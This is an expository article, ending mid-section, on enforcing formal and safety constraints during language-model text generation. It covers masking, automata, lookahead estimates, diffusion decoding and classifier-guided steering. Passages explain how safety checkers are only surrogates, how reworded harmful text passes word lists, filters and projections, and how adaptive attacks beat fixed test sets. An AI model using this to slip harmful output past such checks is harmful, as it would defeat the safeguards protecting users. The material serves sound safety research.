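# Enforcing constraints such as harm avoidance while a language model generates text

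## How text is generated and what it means to constrain it

A large language model is a program that writes text in small steps, each adding a word or a few letters. Between steps, other software can inspect the text so far, change the odds of what comes next, or stop the process. Engineers use this to get valid computer code or database queries from a model, and safety researchers use it to keep harmful material, such as instructions for a weapon or somebody's private address, out of answers. The first use is usually called constrained decoding, where "decoding" means the step-by-step writing. The second has several names (safety steering, guardrails, controlled generation), and the two uses share many techniques.

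Developers can also influence what a model writes by training it on examples of good behaviour or putting instructions in the prompt. Both make compliance more likely, but *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither guarantees the output will obey even a strict formal grammar. Enforcing constraints during generation is an attempt to get closer to a guarantee.

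### Tokens and probabilities

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and their vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. At each step, the model takes in the prefix (the prompt plus the answer so far) and computes a score, or "logit", for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. A sampling program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix, and runs the model again. This loop, called autoregressive generation, ends when the program draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

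The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$P(y_1 \dots y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{i-1}).$$

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a toy model that is asked for a shell command to list files. The model begins with "ls" with probability 0.60, then continues with "-la" with probability 0.60, and after that stops with probability of about 0.83. The complete answer "ls -la" therefore has a probability of 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.83, or about 0.30.

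These numbers depend on the sampling settings as well as the model, so a measurement made at one setting may not hold at another. The program divides all scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A low temperature sharpens the distribution, and a high one flattens it. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt has only one possible answer.

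The model turns the prefix into scores through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token position, and the scores come from the last of these vectors. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that outputs an unsafety score while the model generates text. It uses hidden states that the model computes anyway, so it needs no extra run of the model.

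### What a constraint applies to

A constraint is a condition that the text must meet, and the checker is the program or classifier that decides whether it does. The condition may apply only to the finished text or to every intermediate state, including prefixes, hidden states and any reasoning the model writes before its answer.

A partial text and the finished text can be judged differently. Suppose a model writes "People from that town are all thieves" and then continues "was the pamphlet's claim, and the court records contradict it." A classifier for abusive language might well reject the first half but accept the whole. A harmless beginning can also lead to a harmful text. "For a child's fever you can give" may be followed by the right dose or a dangerous one.

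Which version to enforce depends largely on who sees the unfinished text. If the answer appears on a screen as the model writes it, the reader sees the insult before the retraction. If the system holds the answer back until it is complete, the reader sees only the final text. Wadhwa and colleagues use both kinds of condition in their tests. Their toxicity checker counts an answer as a violation if any prefix of it scores 0.5 or more on a toxicity classifier called Detoxify. Their privacy checker looks for leaked email addresses in completed answers only. Their checker for insecure code can run early without rejecting answers that would pass when complete, because an insecure pattern found in a prefix stays in every continuation.

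Instead of writing from left to right, a diffusion language model starts from a sequence of blanks or noise and fills in many positions over several rounds, so its intermediate state is a partly filled-in text. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) presents a method that applies the constraint at each round. The method works for rules simple enough for a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) to check.

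A second distinction, which matters more for safety, is whether a constraint is formal, meaning that a program can decide exactly whether a text satisfies it. Examples are that the text parses as JSON or that no word has more than five letters. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) lists 36 output constraints, including rules on the structure of the text and on its words or characters. Nine pairs of these constraints are incompatible whatever their settings, such as a requirement that sentence lengths change steadily and a requirement that they alternate.

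A semantic constraint is a condition on meaning, such as harmlessness, and any checker for it is an approximation. As Wadhwa and colleagues put it, harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation must choose a decidable stand-in: a string match, a code analyser, a trained classifier, or a second language model acting as judge. Every guarantee and measured rate holds relative to that stand-in.

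### The ideal target

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defined a target distribution for constrained generation that much later work has adopted. It is the model's own distribution over complete texts, with every text that violates the constraint removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up so that they again add up to one. This scaling preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted texts, so if one was twice as probable as another before, it still is afterwards.

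Rejection sampling is a simple way to sample from this distribution. It generates a complete answer, checks it, and starts again if the answer fails. The method is exact, but it can take a very large number of attempts. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files for a database program, and 2 of 500 samples satisfied the required grammar, or about 250 attempts per usable file.

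To reach the same distribution while writing from left to right, one more quantity is needed. Call $s(x)$ the success probability of a prefix $x$: the chance that the model, continuing from $x$ without interference, ends with a text that meets the constraint. Now let $y$ be a candidate for the next token and $xy$ the prefix it would create. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $y$ on condition that the text ends well:

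$$P(y \mid x, \text{success}) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\; s(xy)}{s(x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for all candidates, so each step multiplies the model's probability for a token by the success probability of the prefix that the token creates, and then rescales. This is equivalent to adding the logarithm of $s(xy)$ to the logit of $y$.

Multiplying the steps together shows that this reproduces the target. Each $s$ in a numerator cancels against the denominator of the next step, leaving the model's probability for the whole text, multiplied by the finished text's success probability and divided by the prompt's. A finished text is either permitted or not, so its $s$ is 1 or 0, and the result is the model's distribution restricted to permitted texts and rescaled. This requires $s$ of the prompt to be above zero. If two rules contradict each other, no permitted text exists and there is nothing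 to sample from. The derivation also covers constraints on intermediate states if $s$ is set to zero for any forbidden prefix and a continuation counts as a success only if it never passes through one.

Park and colleagues call this number "expected future grammaticality", and *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls it "future validity".

### Two tokens

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, can come next. The model gives A a probability of 0.9, but only a tenth of A's continuations satisfy the constraint. It gives B a probability of 0.1, and nine tenths of B's continuations satisfy it.

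| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Success probability of the new prefix | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Chosen under exact conditioning | 50% | 50% |
| Chosen under local masking | 90% | 10% |

The two products are equal, so exact conditioning picks each token half the time. Their sum, 0.18, is the probability of success given the prefix before the choice. Rejection sampling would produce the same even split, but would take five or six attempts on average.

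Local masking is the most common shortcut. It sets to zero the probability of every next token that would make the constraint impossible to meet, and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Here both tokens can still lead to a permitted text, so masking keeps both and still chooses A 90% of the time. In effect, it treats the success probability as 1 whenever success is possible. Nie and colleagues prove that the shortcut is exact only when the success probability is the same for all remaining tokens.

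The same thing happens with real code. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has to name the function for computing the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. The model gives a probability of 57.44% to "matrix_rank", which that version no longer has, 19.21% to the correct "linalg.matrix_rank", and 0.20% to "matrix_power", which does something else. Masking allows the model to begin with "matrix" because some valid names do. After "matrix_", masking forbids the continuation "rank", which had 99.59% of the probability, and the remaining continuations take up that share. The probability of "matrix_power" rises to 57.70% as a result. Li, Li and colleagues calculate that ruling out "matrix_rank" should have cut the probability of beginning with "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%.

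When a constraint is semantic, masking in this strict sense blocks almost no tokens, because a model can turn nearly any harmless prefix into a harmless text, if only by changing the subject. A harmless text usually remains possible until the harmful words have been written. The useful information is how likely the text is to end up harmless.

### Getting hold of the number

Calculating the success probability exactly requires summing over every way the text could continue, weighting each by the probability a neural network assigns it. Nie and colleagues show that this is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, even if the language model picks each token independently. No efficient algorithm is known for #P-hard problems.

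Methods for constraining generation therefore differ mainly in what they substitute for this number. Park and colleagues start with the ones and zeros of masking, then lower the estimates as sampling shows which continuations violate the constraint. Özgü and colleagues train a small model on 1,000 completions per grammar to predict the number from the parser's state. For semantic constraints, *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) samples possible continuations for the most probable next tokens and uses them to estimate how likely a learned verifier is to accept the result. A probe can also serve as a predictor. SingProbe's developers tested theirs by recording its score at the end of a safe prefix, generating eight continuations, and counting how many turned unsafe. Other systems make no explicit estimate and instead stop the answer when an alarm is triggered, alter the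 hidden state, or delete some text and try again.

Enforcing a constraint does not always require accurate estimates. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves that every text its method returns satisfies the rule, however inaccurate the estimates, provided that some token keeps a positive probability at every step. This holds because the method replaces the estimate with an exact check at the last token. Bad estimates still worsen the choice among permitted texts. A semantic constraint has no such exact check, so errors in the estimates can let violations through.

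To match the ideal distribution closely, estimates of the success probability need to be most accurate where success is rare. Nie and colleagues show that if every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, and the average success probability under masking is $\bar{s}$, the error in the next-token distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $\delta/(\bar{s}-\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.11 when $\bar{s} = 0.5$. When $\bar{s} = 0.06$, the bound is 5, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1.

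Even perfect conditioning reproduces the checker's errors. Suppose a checker passes every harmless text and misses 5% of harmful ones. On an ordinary prompt, where 1% of the model's answers would be harmful, conditioning on the checker's approval reduces that share to about 0.05%. On a hostile prompt, where 99% would be harmful, 83% of the approved answers are still harmful, because the harmful answers the checker misses outnumber the harmless ones.

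### How the results are measured

The constraint satisfaction rate is the share of generated texts that the checker accepts, for a given set of prompts and sampling setting. Some methods may give up without producing a text, and leaving these failures out of the count inflates the rate.

Safety is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of hostile prompts that produce text the checker classifies as harmful. This rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. A prompt that works in one of every hundred samples on average has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries. The rate depends even more on where the prompts come from. A fixed attack set is a list of known hostile prompts, or a bank of templates like the one Wadhwa and colleagues use, that stays the same whatever defence is being tested. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. A low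 rate on a fixed set shows that the defence works against those prompts, but it is little evidence of how the defence would hold up against an attacker who has studied it.

Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a harmless request, the opposite error to complying with a harmful one. A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so neither the attack success rate nor the over-refusal rate means much without the other. Even without refusing, a system may alter an answer that was already safe and make it less helpful or less fluent, a less visible problem that Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. Their method has a single threshold that limits the probability of these unnecessary changes, and setting it for greater safety allows more of them.

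## Masking tokens that would break a formal rule

A JSON object, a common container for structured data, must begin with an opening brace. Local masking therefore rules out every other first token, then rules out invalid tokens at each later step. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that, to their knowledge, all the deployed systems they list work this way, including OpenAI's API and the open-source tools Outlines and XGrammar.

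Before the model generates each token, the program must quickly sort the whole vocabulary into permitted and forbidden tokens, so it does most of the work in advance by building a data structure.

### From a rule to a mask

*Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) describes the construction for regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. The expression (foo)+d, for example, stands for "foo" written one or more times and then "d". Standard algorithms turn any regular expression into a finite automaton, a fixed set of states joined by arrows that are each labeled with a character. To read a text, a program starts in a designated state and follows the arrow for each character in turn. The text matches if the last arrow leads to a state marked as accepting. The current state records everything about the text so far that matters for the rule.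 The automaton is in the same state after "foofoo" as after "foo", because the same continuations are valid.

Language models generate tokens, though, and token boundaries don't always match the units in the rule. In code, one token can contain a variable name, an equals sign and the quotation mark that opens a string. Koo and colleagues therefore build a transducer that converts tokens into characters. Combining the transducer with the rule's automaton gives a single automaton whose arrows carry whole tokens. The program does this once per rule, before generating any text. They report that their version compiles rules about 7,000 times faster than an earlier system.

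Suppose the expression above is used with a toy vocabulary of "f", "oo", "foo", "for" and "food", plus an end token. Only "f", "foo" and "food" can begin a match. Suppose also that the model gives "for" and "foo" a probability of 0.3 each, "food" 0.2, and "f" and "oo" 0.1 each. The program sets the logits of "for" and "oo" to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. The other three probabilities sum to 0.6, so dividing each by 0.6 gives "foo" one half, "food" one third and "f" one sixth. The program samples one of these tokens, follows its arrow to a new state, and repeats the procedure from there. After "f", the only permitted token is "oo". After "food", the text is complete, so only the end token is permitted.

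Regular expressions cannot describe nesting of unlimited depth, because a machine with a fixed number of states cannot count an unlimited number of open brackets. A pushdown automaton adds a stack, and it puts a symbol on the stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. Koo and colleagues extend their method to pushdown automata that never have more than one possible move, which is enough for the syntax of most programming languages. If a grammar needs more than that, their system reports an error and the grammar's author has to rewrite it.

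### What the guarantee covers

A constrained decoder is sound if every text it returns satisfies the rule, and complete if it can produce every valid text that the model could have written. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. For example, a decoder that always writes `{}` is sound for JSON. A mask that forbids too many tokens makes the decoder incomplete, while one that forbids too few lets it reach prefixes that have no valid ending. Both properties therefore depend on correctly determining whether each prefix has a valid continuation.

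Local masking ignores length, so it permits a prefix if some valid ending exists, however long. Dang and colleagues point out that a model can keep opening braces, each of them legal, until it hits the length limit and leaves them all unclosed.

Even with local masking, outputs break formal rules often enough to matter. Dang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,000 tasks in which it had to call a software function in a prescribed format, using at most 128 tokens. With local masking and four parallel drafts per task, 95.26% of the outputs followed the rules for JSON and 98.12% followed those for a format resembling Python. Sixteen drafts raised these rates only to 95.40% and 99.20%.

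To fix this, the program works out before generation whether each automaton state can lead to an accepting state with each possible number of tokens left. With no tokens left, only the accepting states qualify. With one token left, a state qualifies if an arrow leads from it to a state that qualifies with none left, and so on up to the full length. During generation, the program masks every token that leads to a state that does not qualify. This raised constraint satisfaction to 100% in both formats. Generation took 10% longer than with no constraint, compared with 8% longer for ordinary local masking.

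A vocabulary may also lack characters that a rule allows. Koo and colleagues give the example of a rule that accepts any hexadecimal number, which may contain the letters A to F, and a vocabulary that covers only the digits 0 to 9. The decoder then cannot write most of the numbers that the rule allows. It is still sound, but it is complete only for texts that can be built from the vocabulary's tokens.

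For rules about what a program means, it can be hard to tell whether a prefix can still become a valid program. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that enforces such rules, for instance that code never mixes up types of data. A type checker would probably reject "1 + myString" in a finished program because it adds text to a number. As a prefix it is acceptable, because it can continue as "1 + myString.length", which adds two numbers. In another example from the paper, the model has to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. The prefix "1+2" can still become "1+221", but "1+2+" has no valid continuation, because the second plus sign completes the number 2, which is even.

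ChopChop builds a finite description of all the programs that a prefix could become, removes those that break the rule, and checks whether any are left. Nagy and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a valid program remains, even if the rule is easy to check on a finished program. Users who write the removal step may therefore have to approximate. If they leave in some invalid programs, the decoder can reach a dead end and have to back up and try another token. If they remove some valid ones, the decoder becomes incomplete, meaning that it may miss valid programs. An exact check on the finished program can keep the decoder sound, so that it returns only valid programs, but it may then return nothing.

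### How masking distorts the choice among valid texts

Even a perfectly accurate mask changes the relative probabilities of valid texts, as the earlier example with two tokens showed. Dang and colleagues give another small example. A model writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a text is valid only if it contains exactly one 1. The valid texts are 001, 010 and 100. They are equally likely under the model, so each should come up a third of the time.

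With local masking, the first digit is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, because both can lead to a valid text. After a 1, the mask forces two zeros, so the decoder writes 100 half the time. After a 0, two valid texts remain, and the decoder writes each a quarter of the time. The length-aware mask gives the same probabilities here, because it also depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on how probable one is.

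Grammar-aligned decoding, the method of Park and colleagues, corrects the odds by learning from earlier samples. It starts with an estimated success probability of 1 for every prefix that the mask permits. If the first sample is 100, the program has recorded along the way that the model would have broken the rule half the time after "1" and half the time after "10". It then lowers its estimate for the prefix "1" to one quarter, which is the true value. The prefix "0" is still unexplored and keeps its estimate of 1, so the next sample begins with 0 in four cases out of five, when the correct share is two in three. Once the program has also sampled 001 and 010, the estimate for "0" drops to one half and the odds are exact.

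The estimates start too high and come down only as the program confirms violations, so they never fall below the true values. But the method scales poorly. The program can soon visit every prefix of the eight texts that three binary digits allow, but in an answer of a hundred tokens it will hardly ever see the same late prefix twice. What it learns about one prompt also does not carry over to the next.

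Another repair is to generate several drafts in parallel. This technique is called sequential Monte Carlo, and Dang and colleagues build on a version that Loula and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025. The program uses masking to extend each draft one token at a time. At every step, it multiplies the draft's weight by the share of the model's probability that the mask left in place, so a draft that needed heavy masking has a low weight. At intervals, the program draws a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights, which tends to copy drafts with high weights and drop those with low weights.

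In the three-digit example, the mask removes half of the probability twice on the way to 100, and only once on the way to each of the other texts:

| Text | Probability under masking | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 010 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The products are equal, as they should be. With a limited number of drafts, the result only approximates the target, but it gets closer as the number grows. How quickly it improves depends on the proposal, the rule that suggests the next token for each draft. If masking has left all the drafts unlikely to end well, resampling can only choose among bad drafts. A better proposal would account for how likely each token is to lead to a good ending.

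### A small model that can look ahead

That likelihood, called the success probability, is intractable to compute for a large language model because each prediction depends on the entire prefix. A common workaround is to compute it on a simpler model that approximates the large one. Ctrl-G (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) does this by combining an automaton with a hidden Markov model.

A hidden Markov model generates text using a fixed number of internal states, called "latent states" here to distinguish them from a language model's hidden states. At each step, the Markov model moves at random to a new latent state and then emits a token with probabilities that depend only on that state. Researchers train it to imitate a language model by using millions of texts that the language model generated. Dang and colleagues used two million, which took about two hours on one graphics processor.

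The latent state and the automaton state together contain everything the calculation needs to know about the past. Let $R_k(z,q)$ be the probability that the text will satisfy the rule, given latent state $z$, automaton state $q$, and $k$ tokens still to come. With no tokens left, $R_0(z,q)$ is 1 if $q$ is accepting and 0 otherwise. For larger $k$,

$$R_k(z,q)=\sum_{z'}P(z'\mid z)\sum_{v}P(v\mid z')\,R_{k-1}(z',q_v),$$

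where $q_v$ is the automaton state that follows $q$ after token $v$. The estimated success probability of a prefix $x$ that has brought the automaton to state $q_x$ is then

$$\hat{s}(x)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid x)\,R_k(z,q_x).$$

Because the values of $R$ do not depend on the prefix, the program can fill in the whole table once for a given rule and look values up as it generates, which makes the method practical. The sum covers every possible continuation exactly, so the error comes from the small model's imperfect imitation of the large one.

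Dang and colleagues used these estimates in the proposal and, in one experiment, also in the weights. On the function-calling tasks with 16 drafts, 71.6% of outputs matched the reference answer, compared with 69.7% when local masking was the proposal. On a test of translating questions into database queries, the new proposal scored 69.1% with eight drafts and local masking scored 67.2%. With a single draft, the new proposal did worse, scoring 56.2% against 59.8%, because one draft leaves nothing to resample. Generation took 3 to 10 times as long as without constraints, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

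These gains in accuracy are modest. Every function call satisfied the format, but more than a quarter were still wrong.

A hidden Markov model uses context poorly. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "they fired the coach after just one", where "season" or "game" would be natural next words. Replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changes a standard hidden Markov model's predictions. Everything the model carries over from the prefix has to pass through its latent state, and the paper proves that this information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of latent states, which is 12 bits for 4,096 states.

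Learning to Look Ahead still uses the hidden Markov model to predict future text, but uses the language model to represent the past. A small trained layer takes the language model's last hidden state and outputs the probabilities $P(z\mid x)$ in the formula above. The table of $R$ stays the same for all prefixes. The limit of 12 bits still applies, but the language model now determines which 12 bits are passed on. The perplexity of the predictions, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by 60% for the next token and by roughly 10 to 15% overall.

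Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested the method on CommonGen, a task in which the model must write a natural sentence that includes several given words. With GPT-2 Large, the method included all the words in 100% of cases. Among earlier methods, FUDGE, which steers generation with a classifier trained on partial texts, did so in 47.0% of cases, and A*esque, which searches ahead for promising continuations, did so in 98.8%.

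The method guarantees the 100% because its automaton excludes any sentence that lacks a required word, regardless of errors in the estimated success probability. A standard hidden Markov model with the same automaton also scored 100%. The better reading of context improved the quality of the sentences, raising their overlap with human-written reference sentences (the BLEU-4 score) from 0.290 to 0.321. This method checks the rule exactly, whereas FUDGE only makes compliance more likely. GPT-2 Large is a small model from 2019, so the rates of the earlier methods are weak evidence of how often a current model would leave out a word.

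### The same machinery applied to toxicity

Yidou-Weng and colleagues use a classifier to reduce toxicity, since there is no automaton with accepting states for it. The classifier combines one learned weight per token, which is simple enough for the hidden Markov model to compute the expected toxicity of all continuations. The method uses this estimate to raise the probability of next tokens whose continuations have lower expected toxicity. It does not forbid any token outright or apply an exact test at the end to reject toxic text.

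The effect on the scores was still large. The researchers had GPT-2 Large continue text openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results with Perspective, an automated toxicity rater. The average maximum toxicity fell from 0.385 to 0.152, and the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 0.254 to 0.015. A standard hidden Markov model did nearly as well, with 0.163 and 0.016. Fluency worsened moderately (perplexity rose from 25.57 to 29.81), and generation took 14% longer.

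The improvement was much smaller on a different task, in which Yidou-Weng and colleagues had Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images, caption pictures from a collection of hateful memes. Both toxicity measures fell by only about a quarter. The method gives no way to predict how much toxicity will fall with a new model or kind of prompt. By contrast, the automaton for a list of required words would guarantee that every output contains them with any model, although Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured this only with GPT-2 Large.

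The classifier's form also limits what it can detect. Because it adds up separate weights, it can distinguish "the man should be shot at dawn" from "the film should be shot at dawn" only by treating the word "man" as toxic in itself. This restriction makes the calculation possible, since a classifier that considered how words combine would usually require going through the continuations one by one.

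### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion model starts from blanks and fills some of them in each round. It predicts a probability for every token at every blank, then a scheduler selects which blanks to fill, and the program samples tokens for those. The filled positions can be anywhere in the text, so there is no prefix for an automaton to follow.

Within one round, however, the problem is easier than for left-to-right models, because the model predicts each blank independently of the others, given the partly filled text. A program can therefore run the automaton along the whole text and add up the probabilities of all valid ways to fill it, without approximating the model with a simpler one. DINGO, which Suresh and colleagues published in 2025, uses this independence to find the most probable valid text in each round. The method in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models*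 instead draws a valid text at random, in exact proportion to its probability. Both methods then keep the tokens at the selected positions and discard the rest.

Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Twist, Don't Tilt* that exact sampling in every round does not, in general, produce an exact sample overall. In their example, a text has three positions, the only tokens are "a" and "b", and the rule requires any number of a's followed by at least one b. The last position already holds a "b". The model will fill the middle position next and then the first, and it starts out giving both tokens equal probability everywhere.

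If the middle token is "b", the first can be either letter, and the text is certain to be valid. If the middle token is "a", the first must also be "a", which has a probability of 0.5 at this point. An exact sampler therefore gives "a" a weight of 0.5 and "b" a weight of 1, and chooses "a" for the middle with probability 1/3.

When the model runs again with "a" in the middle, it raises the probability of "a" in the first position to 0.9. The chance of a valid ending was therefore really 0.9, so the weights should have been 0.9 and 1, and the sampler should have chosen "a" with probability 9/19, or about 47%. The sampler was exact for the model's earlier predictions, but those changed as soon as it filled in the middle token. It cannot correct the error in the next round because that token has already been chosen.

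The general result has the same form. Write $Z(x_t; x_{t-1})$ for the probability of validly completing the partly filled text $x_t$, calculated with the predictions from the round before, and $Z(x_t; x_t)$ for the same probability with fresh predictions. Compared with the correct distribution, round-by-round sampling multiplies the probability of a sequence of intermediate states by a constant and by

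$$\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{Z(x_t;x_{t-1})}{Z(x_t;x_t)}.$$

The bias disappears if the model fills all the blanks in a single round or if the rule permits everything. Otherwise it generally remains, because a diffusion model revises its predictions as it fills in the text.

Because the bias is a product of one factor per round, a program can correct it round by round. Thimmaiah and colleagues run several drafts in parallel, as in the repair for left-to-right models, and weight each by the inverse of its factor. In the example, the draft with "a" in the middle gets a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 9/5, which corrects the odds from 1:2 to 9:10.

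The correction only changes which valid texts appear. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested six diffusion models on 94 tasks that each required a JSON object with prescribed fields. For the two general-purpose Dream models with 7 billion parameters, all outputs were valid JSON with or without the correction, and 98 or 99% had the prescribed fields and types. The other 1 or 2% probably failed because the decoder enforced a regular expression translated from each specification, while the evaluation checked the original specification. With four drafts, the correction about doubled the average time per task, from 21 or 22 seconds to 42.

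### Perfect satisfaction of a surrogate

Some methods for diffusion models change the predictions themselves. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (Christopher, Cardei and colleagues, 2025) adds a projection to every round, which replaces the model's predictions with the nearest set of probabilities whose most likely text meets the constraint. The program searches for these probabilities by making many small adjustments, with a penalty that grows while the violation persists. It stops when the violation is small enough or after a maximum number of attempts.

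The feasibility guarantee holds for convex sets. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not in a ring. Limits on physical quantities often define convex sets. The set of acceptable sentences is generally not convex, and the evidence that the method works for it is experimental.

The small adjustments also need a constraint that changes smoothly, so the program can compute which direction reduces the violation. If the real test gives only a yes or no, a trained network can supply a smooth score instead. Christopher and colleagues suggest using the real test, where one exists, to decide when to stop.

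In their experiment with molecules, they define a molecule as non-toxic if it passes five filters for suspicious chemical structures, chosen from a longer standard list because molecules failed them most often. Every molecule from their method passed all five, while each filter rejected between 8.0 and 16.9% of the molecules from the underlying diffusion model. This shows that the method's molecules lack these five structures, but they could still be poisonous.

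A limit on toxicity works the same way when the constraint is a score from a network. If the method reports no violations, the network scored every text below the limit, but harmful texts that it scored too low may be among them. The projection searches for the smallest change that brings the score below the limit, and rewording a harmful sentence to lower its score may be a smaller change than making it harmless.

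### Why exact rules do not capture harm

Formal rules can prevent harms that a program can recognise exactly. For example, a model that controls other software through function calls cannot delete files, whatever the prompt, if the automaton accepts only calls to a list of functions and none of them deletes files. But if the list includes a function for sending messages, the automaton will accept a threat, because it checks only that the message is a string of characters in the right place.

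A list of forbidden words is a formal constraint that a decoder can enforce perfectly. But most of the harm a text can do lies in its meaning, which can be worded in many ways. The list will therefore miss every harmful text that avoids the listed words, and it will block medical advice, news reports and fiction that need them. Extending the list is of limited help. A sentence with ten places where any of three words would do has 59,049 versions. An automaton can represent all of them compactly, but somebody has to think of the alternative words first, and these versions don't include reordered sentences, descriptions that avoid the key terms, or other languages.

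A program can test exactly whether a passage appears in a collection of documents, so a filter can block verbatim copying from training data. However, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that even a filter that does this perfectly lets memorised content through in altered form. For example, someone's address is just as private after a change in punctuation, but the filter doesn't block it because the altered text is a different string.

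Correcting the distortion that masking causes does not stop a model from rewording a harmful answer, since the correction makes the decoder follow the model's distribution more closely. Suppose a model is about to answer a harmful request and a rule forbids the most obvious word. Exact conditioning removes every text containing that word and keeps the model's relative probabilities for the rest. If most of the remaining texts give the same harmful answer in other words, the decoder will usually write one of them.

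## Predicting from a partial text how it will end

An automaton can check whether a partial JSON object still has a valid ending, but no program can do the same for harmlessness. Methods for semantic constraints therefore train a predictor, usually a classifier or a small language model, and use its output in place of the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, groups many of these methods under "classifier-guided decoding".

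If $\hat{s}(xy)$ is the predicted success probability of prefix $x$ extended by token $y$, the basic formula is

$$P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x)\;\hat{s}(xy)^{\omega},$$

where $\propto$ means that the program rescales the products so that they add up to one. The exponent $\omega$ is the strength. At 0 the predictor has no effect. At 1, with a perfect predictor, the formula gives the ideal target from the first section.

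Suppose a model has written "My landlord is", and the finished text should not insult anyone. The table shows what happens to three candidate tokens in one step.

| | such | a | from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Predicted success | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product at strength 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Chosen at strength 1 | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| Chosen at strength 3 | 25% | 51% | 24% |
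| Chosen at strength 30 | under 0.1% | 8% | 92% |

GeDi, one of the methods described below, used a strength of 30 by default. At that setting the predictor largely overrides the model, and small errors in its predictions have large effects. If the prediction for "from" were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the word's share would fall from 92% to under 1%.

### From gradients to prefix classifiers

PPLM, an early method from *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), changes the model's hidden states instead of multiplying probabilities. It uses a small classifier trained to detect an attribute, such as positive sentiment, from those states. Before each new token, the program computes a gradient, the direction of change in the stored states that raises the classifier's score fastest. It moves the states a small distance in that direction, usually three to ten times, and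 then runs the model on the altered states to get new token probabilities.

Dathathri and colleagues warn that this process, left unchecked, soon produces "fooling examples", texts that score well on the classifier but to which the language model assigns very low probability. They therefore penalise changes that move the next-token distribution far from the original, and blend the old and new distributions before sampling. The repeated updates are also slow. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, compared with 0.06 seconds for the model alone.

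An ordinary classifier would avoid the gradients but would need a separate run for every candidate token, or more than 20,000 runs per step with a typical vocabulary of the time. GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, needs only two runs per step. It uses a small language model trained on labelled texts, each preceded by a code for its label. During generation, the program runs this model on the prefix once with the code for the desired label and once with the code for the undesired one. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn the two sets of token probabilities into a prediction of the label for every candidate token.

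For example, suppose the prefix fits both labels equally well, and a candidate word has a probability of 0.02 under the "non-toxic" code and 0.08 under the "toxic" code. The predicted chance that the text is non-toxic is then 0.02/(0.02 + 0.08), or 0.2. In practice, Krause and colleagues also adjust GeDi's probabilities for the length of the prefix, which makes the method more robust but makes the prediction more of a score than a true probability. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token.

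Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separate language models, an "expert" that they fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" that they fine-tuned on toxic ones. With $P^+$ and $P^-$ for their token probabilities, the formula is

$$P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x)\left(\frac{P^+(y\mid x)}{P^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

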